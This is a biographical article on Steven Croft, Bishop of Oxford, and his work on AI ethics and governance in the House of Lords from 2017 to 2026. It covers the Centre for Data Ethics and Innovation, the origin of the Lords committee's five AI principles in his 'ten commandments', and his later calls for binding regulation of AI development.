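# Steven Croft, Bishop of Oxford, on AI Ethics and Governance in the House of Lords

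## Steven Croft's career and the posts from which he spoke on AI

Steven Croft (born 1957) is a retired Church of England bishop who worked on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence from 2017 to 2026, mostly in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He became a deacon in 1983 and a priest in 1984. According to Church Times' *Bishop of Oxford announces his retirement* (2025), he served in a parish in Enfield, north London, until 1987 and then as vicar of Ovenden, in Halifax. In 1996 he became head of Cranmer Hall, the theological college in Durham where he had trained, and in 2004 he left to lead Fresh Expressions, a movement for starting new kinds of congregation. He became Bishop of Sheffield in 2009 and Bishop of Oxford in July 2016. He entered the Lords in October 2013 and gave up his seat when he retired, after nearly 13 years. He announced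 his retirement date, 31 July 2026, in the Diocese of Oxford's *A message from Bishop Steven*.

Croft sat in the House of Lords as one of the Lords Spiritual, the up to 26 Church of England bishops who have seats by virtue of their office. Five of them (Canterbury, York, London, Durham and Winchester) always have a seat. When Croft entered, the other 21 places went to the longest-serving of the remaining diocesan bishops, so he waited four years after his appointment to Sheffield. The Lords Spiritual belong to no party, but they can speak, join committees and vote on bills as other peers do. Croft could also question ministers and get answers on the public record, and he had one vote in a House of several hundred. Humanists UK, in *Get Bishops out of the Lords* (2024), campaigns to abolish the bishops' seats.

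Croft became interested in AI through his eldest son, Paul, a computer games designer who used to send him articles on the subject, as he recalled in the Lambeth Conference's *Talking about Faith, Science and Artificial Intelligence*. At first he worried about the distant future. He told the Lords in November 2018 that he had lain awake over "conscious machines, killer robots and artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human ability across all intellectual tasks, and he then thought it was at least a generation away. He came to worry more about narrow AI, which does a limited range of tasks, such as recognising faces or scoring loan applications, often faster than any person could. Hospitals, police forces and social services were already using it. He told the House that his stock image of AI had changed from the Terminator to the supermarket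 loyalty card, which quietly collects data about the shopper.

### The Select Committee on AI, 2017 to 2018

Croft's first formal post in the field was on the Select Committee on AI, a temporary cross-party Lords committee of 13 members chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. He told Church Times, in *Bishops identify benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* (2017), that he wanted the Church to have a voice in a debate about "what it means to be human". He also hoped to look into job losses, the control of personal data, the targeting of voters and autonomous weapons. He thought Brexit was keeping politicians from attending to any of these issues.

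A Lords select committee is a small group of members whom the House appoints to investigate a subject. Its powers are fairly standard. The Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies, which the House set up in June 2019, could appoint specialist advisers, "send for persons, papers and records", travel and publish the evidence it took (Parallel Parliament, *Membership Motion*, 2019). Croft was not a member of that committee, though its subject was close to his own. A select committee cannot change the law, spend public money or compel ministers to act. It makes recommendations, which the government answers in writing and may reject. A committee that the House appoints for a single inquiry ceases to exist once it has reported, so its members cannot follow up on the government's reply as a committee.

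Croft was one of 13 people who agreed the text of the 2018 report, which was non-binding. However, its five central principles grew out of a list of ten commandments that he had presented in London that February.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Croft was a member of the first board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The government had announced the centre in the Autumn Budget of 2017, while the Select Committee on AI was still taking evidence, to advise ministers on the ethics of data and AI. It was to find gaps in the rules, set out good practice and tell the government where it needed new policy or regulation. The Digital Secretary, Jeremy Wright, named the board on 20 November 2018 in the UK government's announcement *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. Roger Taylor, the founder of a healthcare data company, was chair.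 The other members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility specialist Lord Winston and Baroness Rock, who had served with Croft on the Select Committee on AI. Members were chosen through an open competition for two-year terms starting on 26 November.

In the event, the first board stayed until the summer of 2021, and Croft later spoke of having served three years. Over that time the centre's staff grew from 3 to 46 and its annual budget reached £4.5 million, according to its review of its early work (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). It published 12 reports. The two largest were official reviews, one on online targeting (February 2020) and one on bias in algorithmic decisions (November 2020). The first dealt with the systems that choose which posts and advertisements a person sees, and recommended that a regulator oversee them, with power to audit their algorithms.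 The second covered policing, local government, financial services and recruitment, and argued mainly that an organisation remains answerable for its decisions whether staff or software make them. Other reports dealt with data sharing between public bodies and the uses of AI during the Covid-19 pandemic, and an "AI barometer" ranked risks and opportunities in five sectors.

The CDEI believed that the government had adopted the spirit of its targeting proposals in the draft Online Safety Bill. The CDEI was judging its own influence, but the draft bill did require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to look at giving researchers better access to platform data, a subject on which the CDEI had made proposals. The CDEI never had the power to write rules, inspect companies or fine anyone, and ministers could ignore its advice.

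In May 2021 Croft told a group of MPs and peers interested in AI that general principles still mattered, but that his time at the CDEI had shown him how much depended on asking the right questions in each setting. In the same talk, which the Diocese of Oxford published online as *Keeping ethics at the centre of the national AI Strategy*, he listed three "dangerous myths", including the belief that ethics could ever be adequate "without external and independent scrutiny".

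Four months later, ministers decided that question against him in the case of the CDEI. On 10 September 2021, the minister John Whittingdale announced in a statement, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), that the CDEI would not get a statutory footing, so no Act of Parliament would define its duties and protect its existence. It also would not report to Parliament separately from its parent department. Its main task would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy", with help from a new advisory board.

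There was a case for the change. When Taylor stepped down in July, he wrote that the debate had moved on from choosing principles to putting them into practice, and he was proud that his staff were working directly with councils, the police and the health service. People who help a department carry out its policy may well achieve more week by week than people who publish reports about it, but they are badly placed to tell the department that the policy is wrong.

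In a Lords debate on advanced AI on 24 July 2023, Croft said that the CDEI "began well but was never established on an independent legal footing" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate*, 2023). It also seemed to him to have moved ever further from the centre of the government's thinking. He had hoped it would monitor what each industry was doing, co-ordinate the work, and involve the public and civil society in the discussion. He asked what ministers now planned to do with it.

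The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the government continued "to collaborate with our colleagues across government", including the CDEI, which led its work on trustworthy innovation. His wording rather supports Croft's complaint, because ministers had described the CDEI as an independent adviser in 2018 and Camrose now counted its staff as government colleagues.

The advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, less than seven weeks after that exchange, according to a notice on the UK government's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). On 6 February 2024 the CDEI was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its name. Officials said in the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) that the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately. A month later, the minister Julia Lopez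 was asked whether the unit would have an advisory board. She answered that it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and could consult experts, including former board members, according to Parallel Parliament's *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024).

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit ended in January 2025, when the department divided its staff among three other teams. The Government Digital Service took over work on the public sector's use of AI, a new AI Opportunities Unit took over work on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy), and a digital inclusion team took over research on public attitudes. In its farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the unit presented this as putting specialists closer to the work, and promised that the Government Digital Service would set up a Responsible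 AI Advisory Panel.

Croft was right on the legal point, since Whittingdale's statement had put the refusal in writing. His sense that the CDEI was drifting also proved correct, and sooner than he can have expected. His hopes for it are more questionable. An oversight role went beyond its 2018 remit, which was to advise, and the CDEI itself argued in 2021 that existing regulators should supervise AI in their own sectors without a single new regulator above them. Much of the practical work also survived the break-up, but the board of outsiders disappeared, and Croft lost the only place inside government where he had been able to speak on AI as an appointed adviser.

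### Rethinking Data and the follow-up inquiry

While he was on the CDEI board, Croft did some work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. The institute's *Rethinking Data* (2020) set out a project to change how people talk about data, how organisations use it and how the law governs it. The institute objected that companies treated data as private property to make money from, that regulators had failed to keep up, and that individuals "consented" to terms they could not realistically refuse. A working group was to draft proposals for new regulation in the UK and the EU. Its chairs were the economist Diane Coyle and Paul Nemitz, a European Commission adviser, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Collaboration with Ada Lovelace Rethinking Data Working Group* (2020). The project led to a report on "rebalancing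 digital power" in November 2022, which the institute later listed among its work on regulation.

The project had no official power, and Croft told ministers in October 2020 that he worked "a little" with the institute. Its views were close to his. The institute drew on Shoshana Zuboff's idea of "surveillance capitalism", the collection of data about people's behaviour for profit, and Croft cited Zuboff in Lords speeches on AI in 2022 and 2023.

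He made that remark to ministers at an inquiry into what had become of the 2018 report. Because the Select Committee on AI no longer existed, the inquiry was held by the Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords' other committees and had just begun to revisit old inquiries. The attendance list in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) shows Croft as one of five members of the former AI committee, including Lord Clement-Jones, who joined the regular members temporarily. The five helped question witnesses in three sessions on 14 October 2020, and Croft asked a question in each.

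He first asked three academics what stood in the way of ethical AI. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, praised his ten commandments but in effect criticised the whole approach. She told him that stating "AI will be used for good" was fabulous but "quite meaningless in terms of what will happen". She wanted simple audits that companies could carry out. Michael Wooldridge, another computer scientist, was more worried about complacency, and mentioned a system in Durham for judging whether the police should hold people in custody overnight. He warned that people stop checking such a tool once it appears to work.

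In the second session Croft asked whether the UK had the right balance between individual privacy and the public good. Carly Kind, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, rejected the choice, arguing that the real imbalance was between both of those and private gain. According to the House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript, Taylor agreed with much of this but insisted that some trade-off would always remain. Croft was questioning the heads of two organisations he worked with, one of whom chaired his own board, and the examination was not hostile. He had declared both interests earlier that morning.

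Croft was more critical of ministers, telling them that the slow progress of the Online Harms Bill was starting to damage public confidence in the government's commitment to ethics. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, blamed the pandemic for the delay and said she hoped to have legislation ready at the start of 2021. Croft called that "hugely encouraging", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee record. Parliament did not pass the resulting Online Safety Act until October 2023.

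The Liaison Committee published its report, "No Room for Complacency", on 18 December 2020. Its main conclusions were that the government should co-ordinate its AI policy better and move from deciding what the ethics are to building them into real systems, as summarised in UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020). Ministers responded in February 2021, but the Lords did not debate the report until May 2022. In that debate, Croft revisited the five principles. Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022) records that he also agreed with Lord Clement-Jones that the country still had no robust body to co-ordinate AI governance. The CDEI had lost its prospect of becoming a statutory body eight months earlier.

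### His posts in the Church

Croft's remaining roles came from the Church. As its lead bishop on AI and technology in the Lords, he was the bishop who would normally speak when the subject came up, but he had no authority over how the others voted. He also became co-chair of the Anglican Communion Science Commission and still held that post when he announced his retirement, according to the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop Steven announces his retirement*. The commission, whose creation the Archbishop of Canterbury led, brings together senior scientists and church leaders from around the world to discuss subjects including the effects of new technology. The Anglican Communion is a family of self-governing churches, so the commission can advise them and put people in touch but cannot give them instructions.

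From 2019, Dr Simon Cross advised Croft on AI and explored the ethics of new technology for the diocese, partly through a regular newsletter. It was an unusual role for a diocese to fund, and Cross called it experimental. In the Diocese of Oxford's *Looking back on seven years of AI and ethics*, which marked his departure in June 2026, Cross recalled that the Church had first asked what it should think about AI, then what it should say, and was now increasingly asking what it should do. The newsletter closed when he left, and Croft made his last speech in the Lords the following month.

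## The ten commandments for AI and the five principles of the 2018 Lords report

In 2018 Croft held that a country should agree on what is right and wrong in AI before it writes detailed rules, and that a short public code could guide developers in the meantime. In *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, published the day the 2018 report came out, Croft (2018) wrote that people could still shape AI but needed "a strong ethical base" to do it. He looked to Europe, and above all to the UK, for that base. He did not expect it to come from Silicon Valley, where he thought companies wanted as little regulation as possible, or from China, which took a very different view of personal data. Church Times' *Artificial Intelligence needs ethics, says Bishop Croft* (2018) reported that he told Politico the matter was urgent because companies were already using AI in ways that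 had outstripped public awareness of what it could do.

In the same post he wrote that developers would need regulating and monitoring, though he meant "the generation after" the first one, whose members he considered "mainly very ethical". This generous view of the industry seems inconsistent with his remark about Silicon Valley, but it explains why he could endorse a report that advised against a general AI law.

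### The inquiry and its recommendations

The House of Lords set up the Select Committee on AI on 29 June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. By Croft's count, it received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses over 22 sessions between October and December. The last two figures match the contents list of the House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* if each organisation counts as one witness. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, researchers in Cambridge and the BBC. The committee had three full-time staff and two seconded advisers, according to the Diocese of Oxford. Croft attended the 28 November session on the misuse of AI and cybersecurity, but he is not on the attendance list for the 17 October session on robot ethics.

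The House of Lords committee concluded in *AI in the UK* (2018) that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It considered superintelligent machines, but decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Many of its recommendations were industrial policy: a growth fund for small AI companies, more doctoral places, more visas for skilled workers and better access to public data. It also sought protections, asking the competition authority to review the big technology companies' hold on data and the Law Commission to clarify who is liable when an AI system causes harm. It wanted new tools for checking whether training data was unfair to some groups, and wanted the ethics of technology included in the school curriculum. It called for a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common ethical framework.

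The committee wrote, "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." It preferred to leave AI to each sector's existing regulators, with more money if they needed it. Several witnesses had argued that no single set of rules could fit every use of AI. Jerry Fishenden, an expert on digital government, pointed out that companies could escape an AI law by no longer calling their software AI. Others feared that early rules would slow British companies down. But the campaign group Big Brother Watch and the research body ORBIT wanted a dedicated regulator, and the law firm Bristows argued that strict rules had made people trust aviation. The committee noted that few of those who wanted regulation could say what it should contain.

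The committee's alternative was an "AI Code" that companies and public bodies would sign voluntarily. The CDEI would draft it "with a degree of urgency", including worked examples and checklists for designers. An outside body, perhaps the CDEI, would monitor the signatories and could withdraw its seal of approval from those that broke the code. The committee offered the five principles only as a starting point for this longer code, which it thought might one day become the basis for law.

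The UK government replied in June 2018 with its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*, accepting the committee's advice against blanket regulation. It did not commit to the summit or to the voluntary code that was supposed to fill the gap left by not legislating. Ministers observed that many of the ethical themes were "not inherently new or unique" and left the CDEI to work out what was needed, after a public consultation on the centre's role.

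### From ten commandments to five principles

Croft presented the ten commandments on 27 February 2018 at a Westminster eForum seminar, before an audience from government, universities and business. Middleton (2018) reported in *Top priest shares 'The Ten Commandments of A.I.' for ethical computing* that Croft had just chaired a debate there on trust, ethics and cybersecurity. The left-hand column below paraphrases the full list in Christian Today's *Bishop issues '10 commandments of Artificial Intelligence'*.

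| Croft's ten commandments | The committee's five principles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design AI for everyone and for the benefit of humanity. | 1. Develop AI for the common good and benefit of humanity. | "For all" became "the common good". |
| 2. AI should be transparent and fair, and people should know when they are dealing with it. | 2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness. | "Transparency" became "intelligibility"; the call for clear signposting went. |
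| 3. AI should not violate the data rights and privacy of individuals, families or communities. | 3. AI should not diminish those rights or that privacy. | "Transgress" became "diminish". |
| 4. Apply AI to reduce inequality of wealth, health and opportunity. | None | Left out |
| 5. Do not use AI for crime, or to undermine democratic values, truth or courtesy in public debate. | None | Left out, apart from the word "deceive" in principle 5 |
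| 6. AI should mainly enhance human work and creativity, not replace them. | None | Left out |
| 7. Every citizen has a right to an education that lets them flourish in a digital and AI-driven world. | 4. Every citizen has a right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI. | Almost unchanged |
| 8. Never develop or deploy AI without considering the ethical consequences. | None | Left out |
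| 9. Never give AI autonomous power to hurt or destroy. | 5. Never give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. | "Deceive" and "human beings" added |
| 10. Governments should steer the best AI research towards humanity's most urgent problems. | None | Left out |

Each of the five principles matches one commandment, in the same order. Some of the phrasing is too similar to be a coincidence, such as "individuals, families, or communities" and the unusual "vested in artificial intelligence".

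The switch to "intelligibility" reflected an argument among the witnesses. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had told the committee that it should always be possible to find out why an AI system made a decision, according to the corrected transcript of the October session. He accepted that this might rule out deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress. The committee concluded that full technical transparency, which would let an expert follow a system's inner workings, was difficult and perhaps impossible for some systems. It thought that most people would find an explanation of the particular decision more useful. It used "intelligibility" to cover both technical transparency and explanations of this kind.

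The new word set a looser standard for showing how a system works, but the committee still said that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant delay. Ministers disagreed, saying that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development.

The word "deceive" has two likely sources. Winfield warned that chatbots, care robots and robot toys could lead people to believe that a machine cared about them. But in his April post, Croft explained the word by citing cyberwarfare and covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. He discussed machines that pass for people under the second principle, asking what would happen when a caller from the bank might be a person or a program. His commandment about signposting had addressed that problem, but the committee's shorter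 wording omitted it.

The committee gave no reasons for leaving out the other five commandments, though its report covers their subjects in separate passages on inequality, jobs, political cohesion and criminal misuse. A cross-party committee may have found it easier to agree on fairness than on using AI to redistribute wealth. It might also have doubted that companies would promise to put human labour first, although IBM and the software company Sage had already published principles calling for AI to augment people rather than replace them. The shorter list contained fewer economic commitments. Croft brought back some of the missing material in his April commentary, where he warned that inequality would grow without deliberate action and that it would be a tragedy if AI's main fruits were better computer graphics and "quicker ways to order takeaway pizza".

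The fourth principle also fits badly in a code for companies to sign. Croft wrote that government was responsible for providing this education, so a company could hardly keep or break the promise.

### Who wrote the five principles

In June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that it was Croft "who proposed the ethical framework of five principles that the committee adopted", according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI*. Croft himself had credited the committee in 2018, writing that "the Committee shaped five principles" towards the end of its inquiry, after listening carefully to people from industry, universities and regulators.

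The dates are consistent with both accounts. On 19 January 2018, Croft (2018) wrote in *Artificial intelligence can do immense good* that members were just beginning to distil their evidence. He presented his ten commandments on 27 February. The order to print the report is dated 13 March, and his membership of the committee ended the same day, according to UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Oxford*. The report came out on 16 April, about seven weeks after his London audience had heard some of its phrasing.

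This order of events means that Croft could not have adapted a published text. It does not prove that he wrote the principles first, because a committee two weeks from finishing a long report would normally have had a draft in circulation, and he could have taken phrases from it. The best evidence for his authorship is the word of Clement-Jones, who was in the room and had no obvious reason to give the credit away, though he was speaking eight years later and complimenting a colleague who was about to retire. Most probably Croft brought a list and his colleagues cut and reworded it, in which case "proposed" and "shaped" are both accurate.

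Others had already proposed the ideas behind Croft's commandments and the committee's principles. Croft selected from these ideas and put them in memorable language. Winfield had helped to organise a group that published ethical principles for robotics in 2011. The government had issued six principles for its own data scientists in 2016. In January 2017 IBM published three principles, on augmenting human labour, transparency, and training for workers and citizens, and these correspond to three of Croft's ten. The innovation charity Nesta published a draft list of ten principles for public-sector algorithms on 21 February 2018, six days before Croft presented his.

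### Influence at home and abroad

In the same speech, Clement-Jones made the larger claim that the five principles had since found their way "in substance" into the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and of the G20. The timing is consistent with his claim, since the OECD adopted its principles in May 2019 and the G20 drew on them for its own the following month.

The Lords' principles partly overlap with the OECD's five main principles, which cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Croft's common good, fairness, intelligibility and privacy all have counterparts among these, and education appears in the OECD's separate recommendations to governments. The OECD did not adopt anything like the Lords' fifth principle, an outright ban on giving AI autonomous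 power to hurt, destroy or deceive, while the Lords' list contains no principle of accountability.

Scholarly attention to the Lords' principles is better documented. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Luciano Floridi, who sat on the CDEI board with Croft, and Josh Cowls compared six sets of principles, including the Lords' five. They found that the six sets largely agreed, and reduced them to doing good, avoiding harm, respecting human autonomy, justice and "explicability", meaning that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it. The comparison shows that the Lords' list was part of the international discussion by 2019. But the overlap makes the list's own influence harder to trace, since the OECD's drafters could have found most of the same ideas in several other places. Clement-Jones cited no document that connects the two texts,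 so it is safest to read his claim as saying only that they are similar.

In Britain the principles had little official effect. In February 2020 Croft was still asking for agreed standards for judging the public sector's use of AI (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles*, 2020). When he asked ministers that October how much ethical AI mattered to them, Caroline Dinenage pointed to the government's own data ethics framework, whose three principles were transparency, accountability and fairness. Lord Hollick, another former member of the committee, then asked whether an ethical framework should be statutory. She answered that existing legal instruments were "sufficient for now", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee.

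### The objection that codes bind nobody

The committee heard the main criticism of ethical codes before it proposed one. It asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company made sure that staff knew and followed its ethical principles. He struggled to answer, saying that as a technologist "it is not my core thinking". The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch said that voluntary measures could not work, because people had not agreed on what was acceptable and would each interpret the principles differently. He thought only law would work. The committee took this criticism seriously. It warned against "a meaningless box-ticking exercise" and proposed an outside overseer to prevent this.

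The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made this argument most fully in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Many AI codes borrow their approach from medical ethics, but he argued that medicine has four supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's welfare, and a long professional history that shows them what good conduct looks like. They also have tested methods for turning principles into decisions, and courts and professional bodies can punish them. Without these supports, he thought, agreement on a principle may hide disagreement about what it means.

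The second Lords principle is open to this objection. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications. One person may call the system fair if it approves the same share of applicants from every ethnic group, and another if it is equally accurate for each group. Where the groups' repayment records differ, the bank often cannot meet both standards, and the principle does not specify which to choose. The fifth principle is much more definite, and it is the only one missing from the OECD's text.

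Some of this criticism is unfair to the committee, which never intended the five principles to be enough on their own. It also wanted checklists, examples, versions for different sectors and someone to oversee the signatories. But ministers did not commit to any of that, so only the most general part of the plan remained, and Mittelstadt's objection applies well to that part.

Croft moved some way towards the critics. In his talk to MPs and peers in May 2021 he said that the debate three years earlier had centred on high-level principles, and he now offered five questions to put to the government's planned AI strategy, or to any other decision about AI. As the Diocese of Oxford published them, they were in substance:

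1. What place do ethics have in the strategy, and what is the evidence for it?
2. Does the strategy have an adequate vision of AI for the good of all?
3. Are the answers consistent with the ethical standards that society applies elsewhere?
4. How will society go on debating the direct and indirect effects?
5. What does AI do to our humanity?

The first question was the most practical, because Croft listed where to look for evidence: the ethical training of those in charge, the time allowed for learning from mistakes, and whether outsiders could examine the work. He called it a myth that "the ethics is done when the rhetoric is right", and wanted to see the commitment in budgets and governance. The third question is also demanding, because a minister has to explain why a child should not have the same right online as offline. The last question is as open-ended as anything in the ten commandments,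 although he illustrated it with loneliness as shops move online and with young people's motivation as their job prospects change.

Questions suit different settings better than a fixed code does, and they put the burden of proof on whoever uses the technology. But they do not resolve Lynch's objection, since a company can ignore a question as easily as a principle.

Croft came closer to meeting it a year later. In the Lords debate of 25 May 2022 he went through the five principles one by one and called them "not perfect, in hindsight", according to the Diocese of Oxford's *AI in the UK* (2022). He did not say where the imperfections lay, but he now tied most of the principles to government action:

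- **The common good.** AI's wealth and power would not be shared fairly "without national and global regulation and investment", and government had to lead, not the big technology companies. This brought back the concern with inequality that the committee had left out of its code.
- **Intelligibility and fairness.** He admitted that this was easier to say than to practise. Algorithms that influence decisions on probation, jobs, loans and exam results needed testing for bias and transparency. He still thought each field should have its own arrangements, as the committee had in 2018.
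- **Data rights and privacy.** He welcomed the Online Safety Bill but expected that more regulation would have to follow.
- **Education.** He judged the government weakest here. Parents needed help with children growing up online, and workers needed better training and "fresh legislation" to promote good work.
- **No autonomous power to harm.** He called this "a major piece of unfinished business" and asked for a United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons.

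In the same speech he said that society needed only to apply its existing ethics to fast-changing technology, not to invent new ethics. He still used the principles to organise the subject, but he no longer relied on developers to follow them voluntarily.

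## From present harms to a call to slow AI development

Croft took the long-term dangers of AI seriously before he later played them down. In August 2017, two months after the Lords set up the Select Committee on AI, he wrote a blog post on why AI mattered. It covered everything from robot vacuum cleaners to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. He noted that existing AI was narrow, but reported that scientists thought the day of intelligent machines was "not far away". He recommended *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how people might build such a machine and whether they could control it. He quoted a reviewer's comment that "Human civilisation is at stake", but gave no estimate of his own.

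The committee's evidence turned Croft's attention to the present, and by November 2018 he said AGI and killer robots were "a generation away and probably more". His examples of real danger were now political advertising aimed at individual voters, companies selling on the data they collected, and computers rejecting job applicants because of biased records without the applicants ever finding out. He had also learned during the inquiry, as a rule of thumb, that people underestimate how much a technology will change their lives and overestimate how quickly.

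He kept to this view for about five years. In a 2019 debate on protecting the interests of future generations, he described climate change as a "deepening environmental catastrophe". On technology, he listed facial recognition, smart cities, decisions made by algorithms and young people's mental health. He did not say that AI threatened the survival of later generations, although this debate was a natural place to do so. In May 2022 he told the House of Lords that even the best AI came "nowhere near the complexity and the wonder of the human mind".

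OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. On 10 June 2023, Croft told his diocesan synod, the assembly of clergy and lay members that helps to govern a diocese, that the program had gained more than 100 million users by January. He also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, had warned that research was moving faster than regulation. In May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and other experts had signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the text that the Diocese of Oxford published, Croft went through the risks behind these warnings: weapons in the hands of bad actors, misinformation that destabilises elections, surveillance that concentrates power, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines.

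Croft did not fully accept the warnings. He told the synod that an autonomous general AI was "probably decades away" and that talk of the Terminator could draw attention from nearer dangers, such as police forces using facial recognition without proper oversight. He wanted more public debate about both the long-term and the nearer dangers. His estimate of when such an AI might arrive had hardly changed since 2018, but he no longer set the distant risk aside.

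By November 2023 he was using stronger language. Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2023) records him calling climate and AI "areas of existential risk in this and future decades". His requests were much milder. He congratulated ministers on the AI summit they had just held, welcomed their support for innovation in machine learning, and complained that trade unions, academics, community groups and faith groups had been missing from the summit. In the equivalent debate the following July, recorded in Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2024), he spoke about work, data and children and did not mention AGI. He came closest when he asked how the new government would approach "untried technologies that have the capacity to cause harm".

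He returned to the subject in May 2026, when he spoke of growing concern about the international competition to develop general AI. In his last Lords speech, in July, he said every example of "future scenario planning" he had read identified growing existential risk. He did not name any of the scenarios, so nobody can check how widely he had read or what likelihood the scenarios assigned to the worst outcomes.

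Croft also used "existential" more broadly than researchers on AI risk, who generally use it for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. In the same July speech he listed "existential risks" to mental health, the climate, truth, community, patterns of work and the distribution of power. Most of these are grave social harms of the kind he had been describing since 2018. He had become more alarmed, but the word alone does not show that he had come to expect extinction.

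### His 2018 timeline against the forecasts of 2026

In 2018 Croft estimated that AGI was at least a generation away, which means 2043 or later if a generation is about 25 years. In November 2026 Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, would arrive before 2028. If Legg is right, Croft's estimate was at least 15 years too late.

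The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both consistent with Croft's "generation away and probably more".

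Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because the institute's was much more demanding than Legg's. Its panel also answered in April and May, before several striking AI results in mathematics that autumn. Croft's estimate is therefore still defensible for the most demanding kind of AGI but looks poor for the least demanding. The practical problem is that in 2018 he treated the distance of the risk as a reason to look elsewhere, when a risk that might arrive in 25 years can still need laws and treaties that take ten years to agree.

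In the synod address and the Lords speeches described here, Croft neither withdrew his earlier estimate nor explained what had changed his mind. His reasons have to be inferred from what he cited at the time. In 2023 he cited the spread of ChatGPT and the warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies. In 2026 he cited the commercial race and the scenarios. These could plausibly have changed a careful non-specialist's view, but they don't show whether he had come to think AGI was close or only that the consequences of being wrong were too serious to ignore.

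### From a voluntary code to binding law

Croft was clearer about why he changed his mind on regulation. In November 2018 he presented the committee's proposed code as a response to people in the field who wanted government and civil society to play a stronger part, "not necessarily to regulate but to benchmark and encourage good practice". He had already written that later developers would need regulating, so he was never against law in principle, but he thought it could wait.

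He wanted regulation sooner where the state was using AI. Public bodies were adopting algorithms to make predictions and help with decisions in fields such as policing and social work, where the person affected often cannot go elsewhere. In a debate reported in Church Times' *Use of algorithms in public sector should be regulated, Lords told* (2020), Croft called for "effective regulation, standards, and codes of practice". He praised the government for signing up to the OECD's AI principles and proposed combining them with each profession's existing ethical codes. He thought the subject was important enough to need regulation but too broad for one regulator, so he favoured separate rules for separate fields, as he still did in 2022.

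Social media seems to be the main reason he came to think waiting was a mistake. When he spoke to the synod in June 2023, he had spent three months working with other peers to strengthen the Online Safety Bill. He said that people would look back on two decades without regulation "with disbelief", and that the country should learn from the damage when regulating the next generation of technology. Parliament had tried to govern the industry only after its companies had grown rich and habits had become fixed.

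The following month he asked ministers to commit to the precautionary principle. The principle is best known in environmental law, where it means that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Croft served on the Lords committee on the environment and climate change and may well have taken the principle from that work. He described it as "a counterweight to the unrestrained development of technology", and cited in support a 1979 encyclical in which Pope John Paul II wrote of humanity's fear that its own products could become the means of its destruction.

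Croft did not say how strong a version of the precautionary principle he wanted. A weak version lets a regulator act before harm is fully proven, while a strong one makes a developer prove that a system is safe before selling it. Critics of the strong version object that nobody could prove any general technology safe, and that delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better diagnosis. Viscount Camrose, the minister, answered Croft on consultation and the CDEI, but did not address the precautionary principle in the extract that Church in Parliament printed.

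By 2026 Croft was asking outright for legislation. In a March speech on chatbots, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Bishop of Oxford debates involving the Home Office* (2026), he backed amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill and warned of "a tsunami of harm". On 19 May he told the House that the King's Speech, in which the government sets out its planned laws, had left "a massive hole" in online safety and in relations with technology companies. According to Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026), he asked, "Where are the laws binding development on superintelligent AI?" His earlier proposals had mostly concerned what people do with AI once it exists, but by asking about "development" he was calling for laws that apply to companies while they are building it.

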